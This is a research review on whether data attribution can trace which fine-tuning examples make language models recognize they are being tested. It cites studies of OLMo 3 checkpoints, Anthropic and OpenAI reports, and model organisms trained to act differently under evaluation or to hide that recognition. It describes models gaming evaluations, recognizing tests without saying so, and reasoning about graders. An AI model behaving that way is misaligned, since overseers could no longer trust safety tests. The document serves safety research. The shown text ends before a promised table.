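# Can data attribution predict which fine-tuning examples instill situational awareness?

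## Evaluation awareness, fine-tuning and the question of cause

Evaluation awareness is a language model's ability to recognize that it is being tested. Data attribution methods estimate how much each training example contributed to a model's behavior. Safety tests are meant to show how a model will act in real use, but a model that recognizes a test may act differently during it, so developers would like to know where this ability comes from. If data attribution could identify the training examples responsible, developers could remove them and retrain to get a model whose test results better reflect how it acts in real use.

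In 2025, Anthropic found that its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model wrote, at substantial rates in some safety tests, that it was probably being tested, and that the rate rose as training went on. For a later model, Claude Opus 4.5, the company removed the categories of training data and training environments that it suspected of encouraging these remarks, but added nothing meant to discourage them directly. An early snapshot of Opus 4.5 mentioned testing less often, but the rate then climbed again, and the finished model ended up about level with Sonnet 4.5. In the system card published with Opus 4.5, Anthropic said it could not fully determine the cause of the remarks. Its best guess was some training meant to help the model think about why a user might send a given prompt. A model that has learned to look for motives will sometimes conclude that the user is testing it.

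The guess is plausible, but checking it would require retraining the model without that data, then doing the same for every other set of data that might be the cause. Attribution methods are meant to narrow down the possible causes by calculation before any retraining.

Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and what circumstances it is in, and its ability to act on that knowledge. The term implies nothing about consciousness. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) repeats the 2023 definition by Berglund and colleagues, which requires a model to know that it is a model and to be able to tell testing from deployment, meaning real use. Evaluation awareness, or test recognition, is the part of situational awareness that consists of recognizing tests.

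### Words, activations and behavior

The easiest evidence to collect is what the model writes. Verbalized evaluation awareness (VEA) is evaluation awareness stated in the model's reasoning or answer, and researchers usually have another language model, the judge, flag it. *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* (Bharadwaj and Kirk, 2026) counts a response as VEA when the judge can quote a passage in which the model considers that it might be under evaluation.

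Measured rates of evaluation awareness depend heavily on the judge's instructions. Donnelly and colleagues had their judge look separately for remarks that the prompt is meant as an evaluation and remarks that it is a test question. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects, Qwen3.5-27B made no remarks of the first kind but made remarks of the second kind in 34.5% of responses. A developer could therefore honestly report a rate of either zero or about a third for the same model on the same exam, depending on which remarks it counted. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) uses different categories, separately counting how often a preview of Opus 4.5 suspected a safety evaluation and how often it suspected a social engineering attack.

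VEA also misses any recognition that the model does not write down. Donnelly and colleagues cite a comparison of Opus 4.5 and its successor, Opus 4.6, by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. When asked after the interaction, Opus 4.6 identified evaluation contexts 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. When not asked, it mentioned an evaluation in 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. Judged by VEA alone, awareness would have appeared to be falling. But *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) points out that a question like "Does this look like a test?" introduces the idea of a test. The model's later answer also does not establish what it made of the original prompt.

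Researchers can also look for evaluation awareness in a model's activations, the numbers it computes between prompt and answer, instead of in what it writes. The usual tool is a linear probe. To build one, researchers take the difference between the model's average activations on test-like text and on deployment-like text. This difference is a direction, and a new prompt's score is how far its activations lie along it. Nguyen and colleagues built several probes for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and the one they chose separated test prompts from deployment prompts with an AUROC of 0.82, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

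In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found a usable direction in all six open-weight models they studied. Across prompts, however, its rank correlation with VEA stayed below 0.19 in absolute value in every model and layer, roughly what a random direction gives. Pushing activations toward the test side while a model was writing did raise its VEA scores, so the direction has some causal connection to VEA even though it does not predict which prompts will produce it. Probes may also be detecting format, since exam questions look different from chat messages. Nguyen and colleagues saw test-like activations on math questions in their deployment data.

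Developers worry most about evaluation gaming, in which a model behaves differently because it believes it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice, who posts on the forum LessWrong, put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment with a tempting shortcut, then added an opening sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The share of runs that took the shortcut fell from 34% to 7%. For the older Fable 5.1, the same sentence lowered it only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and covered a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

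Hsu and Arnesen (2026), researchers at OpenAI, got a different result in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. They saw no significant change when they told an agent only that it was in an evaluation. When they also told it what the evaluation was for, its success rate shifted substantially, in one direction if the stated objective was correct and in the other if it was incorrect. All six of their models also did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable production situations, which one would not expect if the models were behaving well because they knew they were being tested.

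The causal part of the definition of evaluation gaming, the word "because", is hard to establish. Prompts that make a model suspect a test are often prompts it would refuse anyway, so a higher refusal rate alongside VEA is weak evidence that the suspicion caused the refusals. Bharadwaj and Kirk address this by comparing responses to the same question with and without VEA.

A model's words, activations and behavior can show different degrees of evaluation awareness. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports VEA well above earlier models, internal representations that largely distinguish tests from real use, and only modest effects on behavior. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams studied a model organism, which is a model deliberately trained to have a known trait so that researchers can test methods on it. Theirs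 used Python type hints more often in tests than in deployment. When they suppressed every detected mention of evaluation in its reasoning, a gap of 7.0% between test and deployment remained.

This matters for attribution because an attribution method explains a number that someone has to choose, which *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) calls the target function. If the developer chooses VEA, the highest-ranked examples may mostly be ones that taught the model to write about tests. Deleting them could produce a model that recognizes tests as well as before but doesn't say so. That would be worse, since the remarks at least gave the developer a warning.

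Donnelly and colleagues came close to building such a model on purpose. They used synthetic documents to teach Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign in its answer whenever it recognized an evaluation, then trained it on reasoning from which they had removed mentions of evaluations. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of truthful answering, remarks about test questions fell from 43.0% in the original model to 20.0%, while the section sign appeared in 99.9% of the answers. To the extent that the sign tracks recognition, the training data made the model mention evaluations much less often without stopping it from recognizing them.

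A behavioral target can also be ambiguous. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses an audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 in which a judge, using readouts of the model's internals, found that test awareness shaped a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts. cheema objects that this figure doesn't show which way the choices moved or how far. Attribution aimed at the figure would find examples that made awareness affect the model's choices, but the developer still wouldn't know whether those examples made the model safer or more dangerous.

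### Where in training an example can act

A modern language model goes through several kinds of training, each starting from the model that the last one produced:

- Pretraining teaches the model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of web pages, books and code.
- Midtraining continues the same kind of prediction on a smaller, more carefully chosen mix.
- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on example prompts paired with the responses it should give.
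- Preference training shows the model two responses to a prompt and pushes it toward the preferred one, often by a method called direct preference optimization (DPO).
- Reinforcement learning has the model write its own responses and strengthens whatever earns a high reward, for instance a math answer that a program can check.

SFT suits attribution best because its data is a fixed list of examples with fixed responses, and a developer can remove any example and rerun the stage. In reinforcement learning, the model generates much of its own training text during training, so changing the model also changes the data. SFT datasets are still large. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which follows the recipe of the open OLMo 3 models, reports 2.1 million SFT examples, followed by 150,000 preference pairs.

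Because the stages build on one another, "the retrained model" is ambiguous. A developer who deletes SFT examples can measure the trait right after SFT, or can rerun all the later stages and measure the finished model. Bharadwaj and Kirk found that VEA rose and fell from stage to stage in OLMo 3, so the two measurements may well differ. With Opus 4.5, removing data appeared to succeed in an early snapshot but appeared to have done very little in the final model. Deleting SFT examples also doesn't remove anything the model learned in pretraining. Heidari and colleagues could already separate test prompts from deployment prompts in the activations of OLMo 3's base models, before any SFT.

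### The causal question and its weaker cousins

The causal question goes like this: if this set of examples had been absent, how much less of the trait would the retrained model show? Write D for the full fine-tuning set, S for the suspect examples and f for the target function, say the share of test prompts on which the model shows VEA. Then the effect of S is

Δ(S) = average f after training on D − average f after training on D without S

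with both trainings starting from the same checkpoint (a saved copy of the model), and the averages taken over repeated runs that differ only in their random seed, the number that sets such things as the order of the examples. A positive Δ means that S was adding to the trait.

When S is a single example, this is the leave-one-out effect. Measuring it directly for every example in an SFT set of 2.1 million would take at least 2.1 million training runs. Deng and colleagues describe influence functions, which a later section explains, as a way to approximate the effect without retraining.

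However, the effects of deleting individual examples may not add up to the effect of deleting the whole set. If 500 examples all teach the model to open its reasoning with a remark about tests, each leave-one-out effect is close to zero because the other 499 still teach the habit, but deleting all 500 might remove it. Methods that score a group by summing its members' scores rely on the assumption that individual effects add up.

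Weaker claims about training data are easily mistaken for causal ones. The weakest is that an example resembles the trait, for instance because its response contains a remark about testing. One can establish this by reading the data or having a judge read it. When Bharadwaj and Kirk did this for safety prompts that OLMo 3's SFT and preference data share, the judge found VEA in 21% of the SFT responses. In the preference data, it found VEA in 8% of the preferred responses and 1.6% of the rejected ones. Judging by resemblance alone, preference training should have raised VEA, but VEA fell sharply. Bharadwaj and Kirk think the likely reason is that 8% is still far below the rate the model had learned from SFT, so imitating even the preferred responses lowered it.

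A high attribution score is a prediction that a fine-tuning example contributed to the behavior, and it is reliable only if the method's approximations hold for this model and this target. Attribution can still identify examples that don't resemble the behavior they helped produce. If Anthropic guessed right about Opus 4.5, the examples responsible for its evaluation awareness dealt with users' motives and may never have mentioned a test. A good attribution method should find such examples even though a keyword search would miss them.

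The claim that removing the examples reduces the trait is causal, and only retraining without them can confirm it. Even a real reduction may be too small to be useful, such as a drop in VEA from 10% to 9.8%.

The last claim is that a small set of examples accounts for most of the trait. A developer who hopes to remove the trait by deleting a few examples needs this to be true, but it may be false even where attribution works perfectly. If a hundred thousand examples each contribute a little, no method can find a small set that accounts for most of the trait. So when deleting the top-scored examples has little effect, either the scores were inaccurate or the trait came from many examples, and a developer can't determine which from that result alone.

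### The removal test

The standard check is the removal test, in which researchers score every example, delete the top-scored ones, retrain from the same checkpoint with the same settings, and compare the trait in the retrained and original models. Anthropic's data deletion for Opus 4.5 was a practical fix that falls well short of this test, because Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 differ in far more than the deleted data.

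A drop in the trait after deletion is weak evidence by itself that the deleted examples caused the trait. Deleting data means either less fine-tuning or more repetition of the remaining examples, and either can shift a trait that SFT helped to create. The random-removal baseline controls for this by repeating the test with an equal number of examples deleted at random. Suppose a model has 10% VEA and 100,000 fine-tuning examples, and VEA drops to 7% when its developer deletes the 1,000 examples with the highest scores. If deleting 1,000 random examples leaves VEA at 9.9%, the high-scoring examples contributed more to VEA than random ones did, but if random deletion also lowers it to 7%, the scores were no better than a random choice.

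Random deletion is a weak baseline. Top-scored examples may be longer than average, so that deleting them removes more text, and a fairer comparison would match for length. A developer should also want to know whether deleting 1,000 examples that a judge flagged for VEA works just as well, because flagging takes much less compute than attribution.

Two training runs on identical data with different seeds produce different models. Deng and colleagues say this randomness makes evaluation by retraining less reliable, in addition to the compute it requires. VEA is hard to evaluate this way because it is often rare. Bharadwaj and Kirk estimate an effective sample of about 200 for each point on their stage-by-stage curves. At a true rate of 5%, a sample of that size has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. The difference between two such measurements has a standard error of about 2.2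 points, so a drop from 5% to 3% would be well within the noise.

More test prompts reduce that error, but only more training runs can average out the variation between runs. A sound removal test therefore repeats both the targeted deletion and the random deletion over several seeds. If each random run also deletes a different random set, those runs show how much VEA varies without targeted deletion, and the targeted deletion has to change VEA by more than that.

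## Where evaluation awareness appears in real training pipelines

A removal test has to start from a particular training stage, so it helps to know at which stage evaluation awareness appears. Outsiders usually can't find out, because most developers release only the finished model. But for OLMo 3, the Allen Institute for AI published checkpoints from every stage of training and the datasets it used after pretraining.

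### The OLMo 3 checkpoints

*Verbalized Eval Awareness Inflates Measured Safety* (2026), a study by Aranguri and Bloom for the interpretability company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute, made the OLMo models a test case. They ran open-weight models on about 19 benchmarks, many made of harmful requests, and had a judge look for VEA in the reasoning. It appeared in roughly 3–6% of responses. In those responses, the models refused harmful requests 3 to 18 percentage points more often than in the rest, so they looked safer than they would have without VEA.

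Aranguri and Bloom also found that VEA nearly doubled from OLMo-3-32B-Think to its successor, OLMo-3.1-32B-Think. According to their model cards, the two models share a pretrained base, SFT data, preference data and reinforcement learning data. The successor had about three more weeks of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program can check the answer.

Bharadwaj and Kirk tried to trace the source of the VEA. They used the judge and the safety benchmarks from Aranguri and Bloom, and gave every checkpoint the same 444 prompts, with 100 each from Fortress, JailbreakBench, AdvBench and HarmfulQA, and 44 from AgentHarm. All are harmful requests, jailbreak attempts or invitations to misuse an agent. Each checkpoint answered every prompt eight times, for a total of 3,552 responses.

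Across five pretraining checkpoints, VEA never rose far above 1% of reasoning passages, and it was about 1.2% at the last checkpoint, step 656,000. The model did become better at producing reasoning passages, with the share of responses that closed their reasoning in the required format rising from zero to 68%. Base models haven't learned to follow instructions, so Bharadwaj and Kirk had to use a prompt format from the later reasoning models, and they treat the 1% as an estimate that depends on this setup.

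VEA was already high at the earliest SFT checkpoints and drifted slightly down over the rest of that stage. It had dropped sharply by the one checkpoint available from preference training (DPO). RLVR started from that checkpoint and raised VEA again. Over ten checkpoints between steps 50 and 2,300, VEA rose by a factor of 2 to 2.5 on Fortress and about 1.5 on average across the five benchmarks. The rise wasn't smooth, but VEA tended to go up and down on the benchmarks together, which suggests a general tendency in the model more than anything specific to one set of prompts. VEA was lowest throughout on Fortress, whose prompts are realistic and full of context, and much higher on bare harmful requests.

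Evaluation gaming was harder to trace. When Bharadwaj and Kirk compared answers to the same Fortress question, the model refused somewhat more often in answers with VEA than in those without. This gap tended to widen during RLVR, though the data were noisy, and it showed no clear trend during SFT.

One reader worried that the jump at SFT might come from a change of judge, since a draft in the project's code repository mentioned three judges. Bharadwaj and Kirk replied that the draft was out of date and that the published results use the same judge at every stage.

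### What the training data contain

The rise during SFT most likely comes from the SFT data. Bharadwaj and Kirk's audit, described in the previous section, covered 6,735 safety prompts. VEA appeared in 21% of the SFT responses, which were generated by DeepSeek-R1, compared with 8% of the preferred responses, from Qwen3-32B, and 1.6% of the rejected responses, from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. OLMo 3 may therefore have learned to remark on tests largely by imitating DeepSeek-R1.

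21% of 6,735 is about 1,400 responses, in an SFT set of some 2.1 million examples. If those responses are the source, a developer could delete them and lose less than 0.1% of the set. The true number is probably higher, because the audit covers only prompts that the two datasets share. The audited datasets were also released under the 7B model's name, while the RLVR checkpoints belong to the 32B model, so the data may not exactly match the model.

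This evidence is correlational, because Bharadwaj and Kirk removed no examples and retrained no model. Another explanation also fits the numbers. SFT taught OLMo 3 to write long reasoning like DeepSeek-R1's, and a model that thinks at length about what a user wants will sometimes consider that it is being tested, even without examples that say so. Deleting the 1,400 examples with explicit remarks and retraining would help distinguish the two explanations. VEA should fall a good deal if the model learned it from those remarks, but very little if the model learned it from a general habit of thinking about users, spread over a great many examples.

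The fall during preference training is more puzzling. Bharadwaj and Kirk put it down to the preferred responses containing less VEA than the SFT responses. A commenter objected that DPO doesn't simply imitate the preferred responses. It raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the model at the start of the stage.

The commenter's argument uses a toy model in which each response either contains VEA or doesn't, independently of everything else. Let *a* be the share of preferred responses with VEA, *b* the share of rejected responses with VEA, p₀ the model's rate before DPO and p its rate afterward. Pairs in which both responses contain VEA, or neither does, cancel out. Pairs with VEA only in the preferred response, a share a(1 − b) of the total, push the rate up. Pairs with VEA only in the rejected response, a share b(1 − a),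 push it down. The DPO loss is lowest where

log[p/(1 − p)] = log[p₀/(1 − p₀)] + (1/β) · { log[a/(1 − a)] − log[b/(1 − b)] }

where β is a setting that controls how far the model may move from its starting point. The rate therefore rises whenever *a* is greater than *b*, and the rate in the SFT data doesn't enter into it. With a = 8% and b = 1.6%, about 7.9% of pairs push VEA up and 1.5% push it down, so the toy model predicts an increase.

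Since VEA fell, something the toy model leaves out must have caused the drop. The commenter suggests that the effect may depend on the prompt, or that VEA is tied to other features of the answers, because DPO reinforces a whole answer at once. The second explanation seems plausible because the pairs were written by a 32-billion-parameter model and a 0.6-billion-parameter model, which differ in nearly everything about how they reason. Training toward one and away from the other could reduce VEA as a side effect. Bharadwaj and Kirk had only one checkpoint from the stage, so they couldn't tell whether the drop was gradual or abrupt, and they were trying to rerun the stage to find out.

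Another commenter questioned whether all of this is evaluation awareness. In some of the flagged passages, the model wonders whether a user is joking or "testing the AI's boundaries". That is suspicion of a jailbreak attempt, which a model can also have in ordinary use, so refusing for this reason doesn't necessarily mean it is behaving better than it would in deployment. The worrying case is a model that behaves well in an alignment audit because it has recognized the audit. The commenter sees a spectrum between the two cases and admits that the line is hard to draw. Most of the prompts in the OLMo study are closer to the jailbreak case, so the SFT examples that cause this kind of VEA may not be the ones that would matter in an audit.

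### The same models with other prompts and judges

Heidari and colleagues measured four checkpoints of OLMo 3, in both the 7B and 32B sizes, and got a different curve. Their prompts came from MASK, an honesty benchmark that pressures the model to say something it believes is false, for instance as a spokesperson denying a scandal. Each checkpoint answered 1,000 prompts three times. A strict judge scored each response as 0 (no sign of awareness), 1 (weak or ambiguous), 2 (explicit) or 3 (the model changes its answer because of it). It was told to choose the lower score when in doubt. A loose judge, given hardly any guidance, then scored the same responses from 0 to 100. The table gives the share of responses that scored above zero.

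| Checkpoint | 7B, strict judge | 32B, strict judge | 7B, loose judge | 32B, loose judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.5% | 0.9% | 9.2% | 14.9% |
| After SFT | 3.7% | 3.4% | 66.8% | 63.9% |
| After preference training | 2.5% | 3.8% | 58.4% | 56.7% |
| Final reasoning model | 3.2% | 6.1% | 57.6% | 59.8% |

The rise at SFT appears in every column, but the collapse at preference training does not. The strict judge found a drop of about a third in the 7B model and a slight increase, well within the noise, in the 32B model. The 32B model's later rise, from 3.8% to 6.1%, agrees with what Bharadwaj and Kirk saw during RLVR.

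Differences in the prompts may explain much of the disagreement. If preference training mainly changed how the model handles harmful requests, VEA would fall on JailbreakBench and stay the same on MASK. Prompts also mattered a great deal in *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness*, which surveyed open-weight models in scenarios that tempt an agent to misbehave and found almost no VEA in most of them. Removing instructions about the model's own thinking from the system prompt eliminated awareness even in capable models. Truncation may also contribute to the disagreement, because Heidari and colleagues cut responses off at 1,024 tokens and would miss a remark late in a long chain of reasoning.

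The choice of judge matters at least as much. On the OLMo models after SFT, the loose judge gave a positive score to 57–67% of responses and the strict judge to 3–6%. The two judges agreed on individual responses barely more than chance would predict, with a Cohen's kappa of at most 0.09, where 1 is perfect agreement. Of the 80 responses that Heidari and colleagues read because the loose judge had scored them high and the strict judge zero, only four explicitly mentioned an evaluation. The rest mostly contained reasoning about instructions or about staying in a role. A developer who used the loose judge's score as a target for attribution would therefore mostly be looking for examples that taught OLMo 3 to reason about its instructions or role.

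Even the strict judge's scores are mostly 1s, and in a sample of the responses it scored 1 and the loose judge scored high, two-thirds had wording like "the user might be testing me". The commenter on the OLMo study objected to the same kind of borderline material. If only scores of 2 and 3 count, the trend in the 32B model reverses, from 16 responses out of 3,000 in the base model to 2 after SFT and 4 at each later checkpoint. These counts are far too small to support a conclusion, and the base model answered without a reasoning mode. Still, SFT raises VEA here only if ambiguous remarks are included.

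Heidari and colleagues also built a probe on the models' activations, using 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in framing, such as whether the model was talking to a real user or an AI evaluator. The probe worked to some extent even in the base models, did clearly better after SFT, and stayed about the same from then on. Its direction hardly moved after SFT, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.998 between the later checkpoints, where 1 means identical. Between the base model and the later checkpoints, the similarity was 0.72 for the 7B model and 0.83 for the 32B model. SFT therefore sharpened and partly rotated a distinction the models had already learned in pretraining.

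Preference training and RLVR changed how often OLMo 3's outputs mentioned tests (VEA), on at least some prompts, but barely changed the internal direction measured by the probe. Probe scores and VEA on individual prompts were weakly related, and equally so at every checkpoint.

### What Anthropic has said about its own data

Anthropic doesn't publish checkpoints or training data, so outsiders depend on its account. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), Anthropic reported that the model refused or called out the scenario as a suspected test in about 13% of the transcripts from its automated audits. Outside testers found higher rates. On the UK AI Security Institute's scenarios, an early snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being in an evaluation 16.6% of the time, compared with 3.5% for Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Opus 4.1. Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests models for deception, found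 unambiguous references to being evaluated in 58% of cases, compared with 22% for Opus 4.1.

But the snapshot did no better than earlier models when the Institute asked it directly whether a situation was an evaluation. Anthropic concluded that the ability to recognize tests may have been present near the start of post-training and then became more salient to the model. This explanation fits the OLMo 3 probe results well.

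Anthropic suspected that its safety training had contributed to evaluation awareness, because it had broadened that training to cover behaviors similar to the ones it tested. In transcripts from late in training, staff found the model's remarks about being tested mostly in environments about high-stakes agent behavior. Some of these environments resembled "honeypots", artificial scenarios that give the model an opportunity to do something seriously wrong. Anthropic's interpretability team compared an early snapshot with the final model using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into features that people can often label. On honeypot prompts similar to those in training, a feature for fake or suspicious content had grown more than any other. The team measured this on the prompts alone, so the model's remarks about testing can't explain the growth.

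For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic stopped training on anything resembling a honeypot. In the system card, Anthropic says it believes it reduced evaluation awareness by removing parts of the training pipeline that had accidentally encouraged such reasoning. That reduction is relative to Claude Haiku 4.5, the Anthropic model most prone to evaluation awareness, so it doesn't amount to a successful removal test. Opus 4.5 showed no less evaluation awareness than Sonnet 4.5 and more than the older Opus 4.1. It raised the possibility that it was being tested in fewer than 10% of about 1,800 audit investigations.

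Opus 4.5 differs from Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 in much more than the deleted data. Anthropic also replaced the deleted honeypots with ordinary user requests in which an unethical solution would be convenient. It mainly suspects that the remaining VEA comes from training the model to think about the motives behind prompts, which sounds close to this replacement data. If so, the deletion may have reduced VEA and the replacement may have raised it again. Anthropic doesn't report a run that separates the two effects, and nobody outside the company can check.

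On the day of the release, Tim Hua, who has worked on suppressing evaluation awareness by steering activations, raised a similar doubt. He noted in *Thoughts On Evaluation Awareness in Claude Opus 4.5* (2025) that it was unclear whether Anthropic had removed only the honeypots. He also offered a different explanation for the remaining VEA: recognizing an alignment test tells the model how to act, which helps it earn reward in reinforcement learning. If Hua is right, more realistic training scenarios won't eliminate VEA, and deleting a category of examples probably won't either.

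Results from later models didn't settle the matter. Anthropic reported lower VEA for Claude Opus 4.6 than for Opus 4.5 but warned that the model can often tell evaluations from real use without saying so, according to the system card quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026). *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, reports that Anthropic's readings of the model's activations pointed to unvoiced awareness in 6.5% of audit turns, while the model voiced awareness in only 1.1%. In June 2026, Anthropic described "significant" rates of evaluation awareness and of reasoning about being graded in Claude Mythos 5, again not always verbalized. Anthropic also reported high rates of VEA for Claude Sonnet 5, so VEA did not stay low, whatever Anthropic removed in 2025.

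### Growth without examples to imitate

The best evidence for an explanation like Hua's comes from *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), published by OpenAI in collaboration with Apollo Research. The paper studies part of the training of OpenAI's o3 model, a run of reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities that came before any safety or alignment training. On alignment evaluations, the share of responses that mentioned being in such an evaluation grew from 2% to 20.6% over the run, although the run included no alignment environments. On capability evaluations, the share stayed at zero.

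They use the broader term metagaming for any reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the scenario's story. A model that reasons about whether hidden tests will run on its code is metagaming, whether or not it also reasons that it is being evaluated. Metagaming increased on both alignment and capability evaluations.

In one scenario, where the model is under pressure to falsify a log, metagaming rose steadily while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same. This suggests that the model wasn't just mentioning more of everything because it reasoned more. Another comparison suggests that incentives matter. The researchers told the model that it was in an evaluation and that scoring above a threshold would block its deployment. Reasoning about the evaluation increased over training in this version, but not in a version where scoring below the threshold would block deployment.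 If the model had merely picked up a verbal habit, the increase should have appeared in both versions.

The model also increasingly used words like "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" to refer to whatever was grading it, which the researchers noticed only through extensive manual reading. A judge looking for the word "test" would miss many of these references.

Alignment training afterward had mixed effects. Metagaming fell slightly on an impossible coding task, from 62.1% to 58.3%, but more than doubled on a task that gives the model an incentive to underperform on purpose, from 23.5% to 54.5%. On the log scenario, it dropped from 54.9% to 2.7%, and the falsified logs nearly disappeared too. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they can't yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or to stop writing its metagaming down.

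This result is awkward for data attribution because OpenAI's run had no fixed list of responses containing the behavior, whereas OLMo 3's SFT stage has 1,400 identifiable ones. OpenAI's tasks also weren't about alignment tests. If reasoning about the grader helps a model earn reward on many different tasks, each task contributes a little to the trend, and deleting any small group of them should leave it in place. The Allen Institute hasn't released the responses that OLMo 3 generated during RLVR, so Bharadwaj and Kirk couldn't extend their audit to the stage they consider most interesting.

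### From a whole stage to a single example

Comparing a model before and after SFT amounts to a removal test on the entire SFT set D, because training on no examples leaves the starting checkpoint unchanged. In the notation of the previous section, it measures Δ(S) with S = D. It gives the total effect of SFT but not how much each example contributed.

Suppose SFT raises VEA by ten points. The rise could come from a few examples or from very many, or one group could add fifteen points while another subtracts five. The last case is realistic because 79% of the SFT responses to the shared safety prompts contain no VEA and presumably teach the model to answer without it. Similarly, preference training lowered VEA overall, but some of the pairs may well have raised it.

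A training stage also changes several things at once. SFT introduced new data, a new format and the habit of writing out reasoning, without which VEA has hardly anywhere to appear. The comparison between OLMo 3 and OLMo 3.1 is cleaner because the datasets stayed the same. VEA still nearly doubled, and attribution scores for the dataset entries can't explain that increase unless the method also accounts for how long the model trained on them.

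The effect of a stage also depends on the stages before it. Preference training lowered VEA in a model where SFT had just made it common. If the developer had first deleted the 1,400 examples, preference training might have had little VEA left to suppress, and RLVR might have raised it to about the same final level. Each stage of OLMo 3 also ran only once in these comparisons, so nobody knows how much the curve would change with another random seed.

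Stage comparisons still help decide where to run attribution. VEA is near 1% after pretraining and high early in SFT, so the SFT data are a sensible target, and the checkpoint right after SFT is the cleanest place to measure the result. The audit also identifies a specific group of suspect examples, and a removal test could compare deleting them with deleting an equal number of random examples. Deleting SFT examples should at most undo the sharpening that SFT added to the internal distinction Heidari and colleagues found.

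## Experiments that create evaluation awareness by fine-tuning

In OLMo 3, VEA jumped during SFT, but Bharadwaj and Kirk could only infer which examples caused it. Other researchers have chosen training data meant to produce some form of evaluation awareness, then checked whether it appeared. Because they know the cause in advance, their models are natural test cases for attribution.

### The type-hint organism

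Tim Hua and colleagues built the most widely reused of these models for *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (2025). They trained Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B, an open-weight reasoning model, to write Python type hints during evaluation and omit them in deployment. Type hints are optional labels that state what kind of data a function expects. They are harmless, a program can count them, and they have no obvious connection to evaluation unless a model is trained to make one.

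The training had two steps. The first was synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), in which researchers have a language model write many documents set in a world where some chosen fact is true, then train another model to predict the text, as in pretraining. Hua and colleagues used about 115 million tokens (word fragments) of these documents, covering three facts: that the model uses type hints in evaluations but not in deployment, that a fictional company called Wood Labs evaluates AI models, and that the model uses emoji with real users. The second step was expert iteration. In each of four rounds, the researchers sampled the model's answers to coding questions framed as evaluations, kept the answers with type hints, and trained the model on them. The four rounds used 41,290 examples in total.

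The finished organism therefore learned from both descriptions and demonstrations of the behavior. Hua and colleagues also trained a simpler version on documents alone, which is more informative about attribution. According to its documents, evaluators prefer professional-looking Python code, including type hints, while ordinary users prefer short, simple code. In a small study, UK AISI (the UK AI Security Institute) gave this version coding problems with prompts announcing either an evaluation or a deployment. It used type hints about 70% of the time when the prompt announced an evaluation and 12% when it announced a deployment. The original model used them 11–12% of the time in both cases. The training data contained no prompts like these, so the gap of 58 percentage points comes from what the model learned from documents about evaluators' preferences.

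However, the gap depends heavily on how the prompts are worded. UK AISI chose the pair of prompts that gave the largest difference, and most other wordings with nearly the same meaning gave a much smaller one. The Wood Labs versions responded less reliably to the chosen prompts. Anyone attributing the type hints to particular documents would have to choose the test prompts first, and other prompts might give a different ranking of the documents.

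When the simple organism reasoned before answering, nearly all its extra type hints came with VEA. When UK AISI told it to answer immediately, VEA almost disappeared, but type hints still appeared in about 25% of answers to evaluation prompts, compared with 11% of answers to deployment prompts. UK AISI also resampled responses with VEA until the model produced one without it, and about half of the replacements still contained type hints. One likely reason is that the model can reason about "professional coding standards", which leads to the same code without mentioning a test.

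Montoya and colleagues' resampling experiment left a gap of 7 points in a Nemotron organism, but the same method left a gap of 65.3 points in a smaller Qwen3.5 replication. How much of the behavior remains without VEA evidently depends heavily on the model.

UK AISI's prompts include a statement that the organism is being evaluated, so it only had to learn how to act in an evaluation, not how to recognize one. Of the documents used in these experiments, only the Wood Labs documents taught a new cue for recognizing an evaluation. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* uses separate probes for recognizing the situation and for choosing the action in the activations of an organism fine-tuned for evaluation-aware behavior. Steering along one of the recognition probes increased the test behavior without a proportional increase in VEA. Attribution on the simple organism, with type hints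 as the target, would mostly find where it learned its response to tests, whereas a developer studying OLMo 3 would want to know where the model learned to suspect that it is being tested.

### A marker for unstated recognition

The organism that Donnelly and colleagues made from Qwen3.5-27B comes closer to this, because it has to infer from the prompt whether it is being evaluated. Their documents describe a fictional company, Guild AI, whose X100 models put a section sign in their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. The researchers wrote 11 key facts about this world and had GPT-4.1 propose 75 document types for each fact and 40 ideas for each type, then write up to ten documents for each idea. This produced 164,470 documents, or about 90 million tokens.

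After training on the documents alone, the model could already use the sign, but it reasoned at length about whether to do so. Donnelly and colleagues had another model remove this reasoning from the responses, then used the edited versions for SFT (5,000 responses) and DPO (31,644 preference pairs). For both stages, they kept only evaluation responses that contained the sign and deployment responses that didn't. An attribution method that covered only the SFT data might therefore give high scores to responses containing the sign, even though the model had learned the rule earlier from the documents.

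The table shows the share of answers with the sign on four datasets. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions, HarmBench contains harmful requests, and WildChat contains real chatbot conversations. For the last three columns, the system prompt identified the model as an X100.

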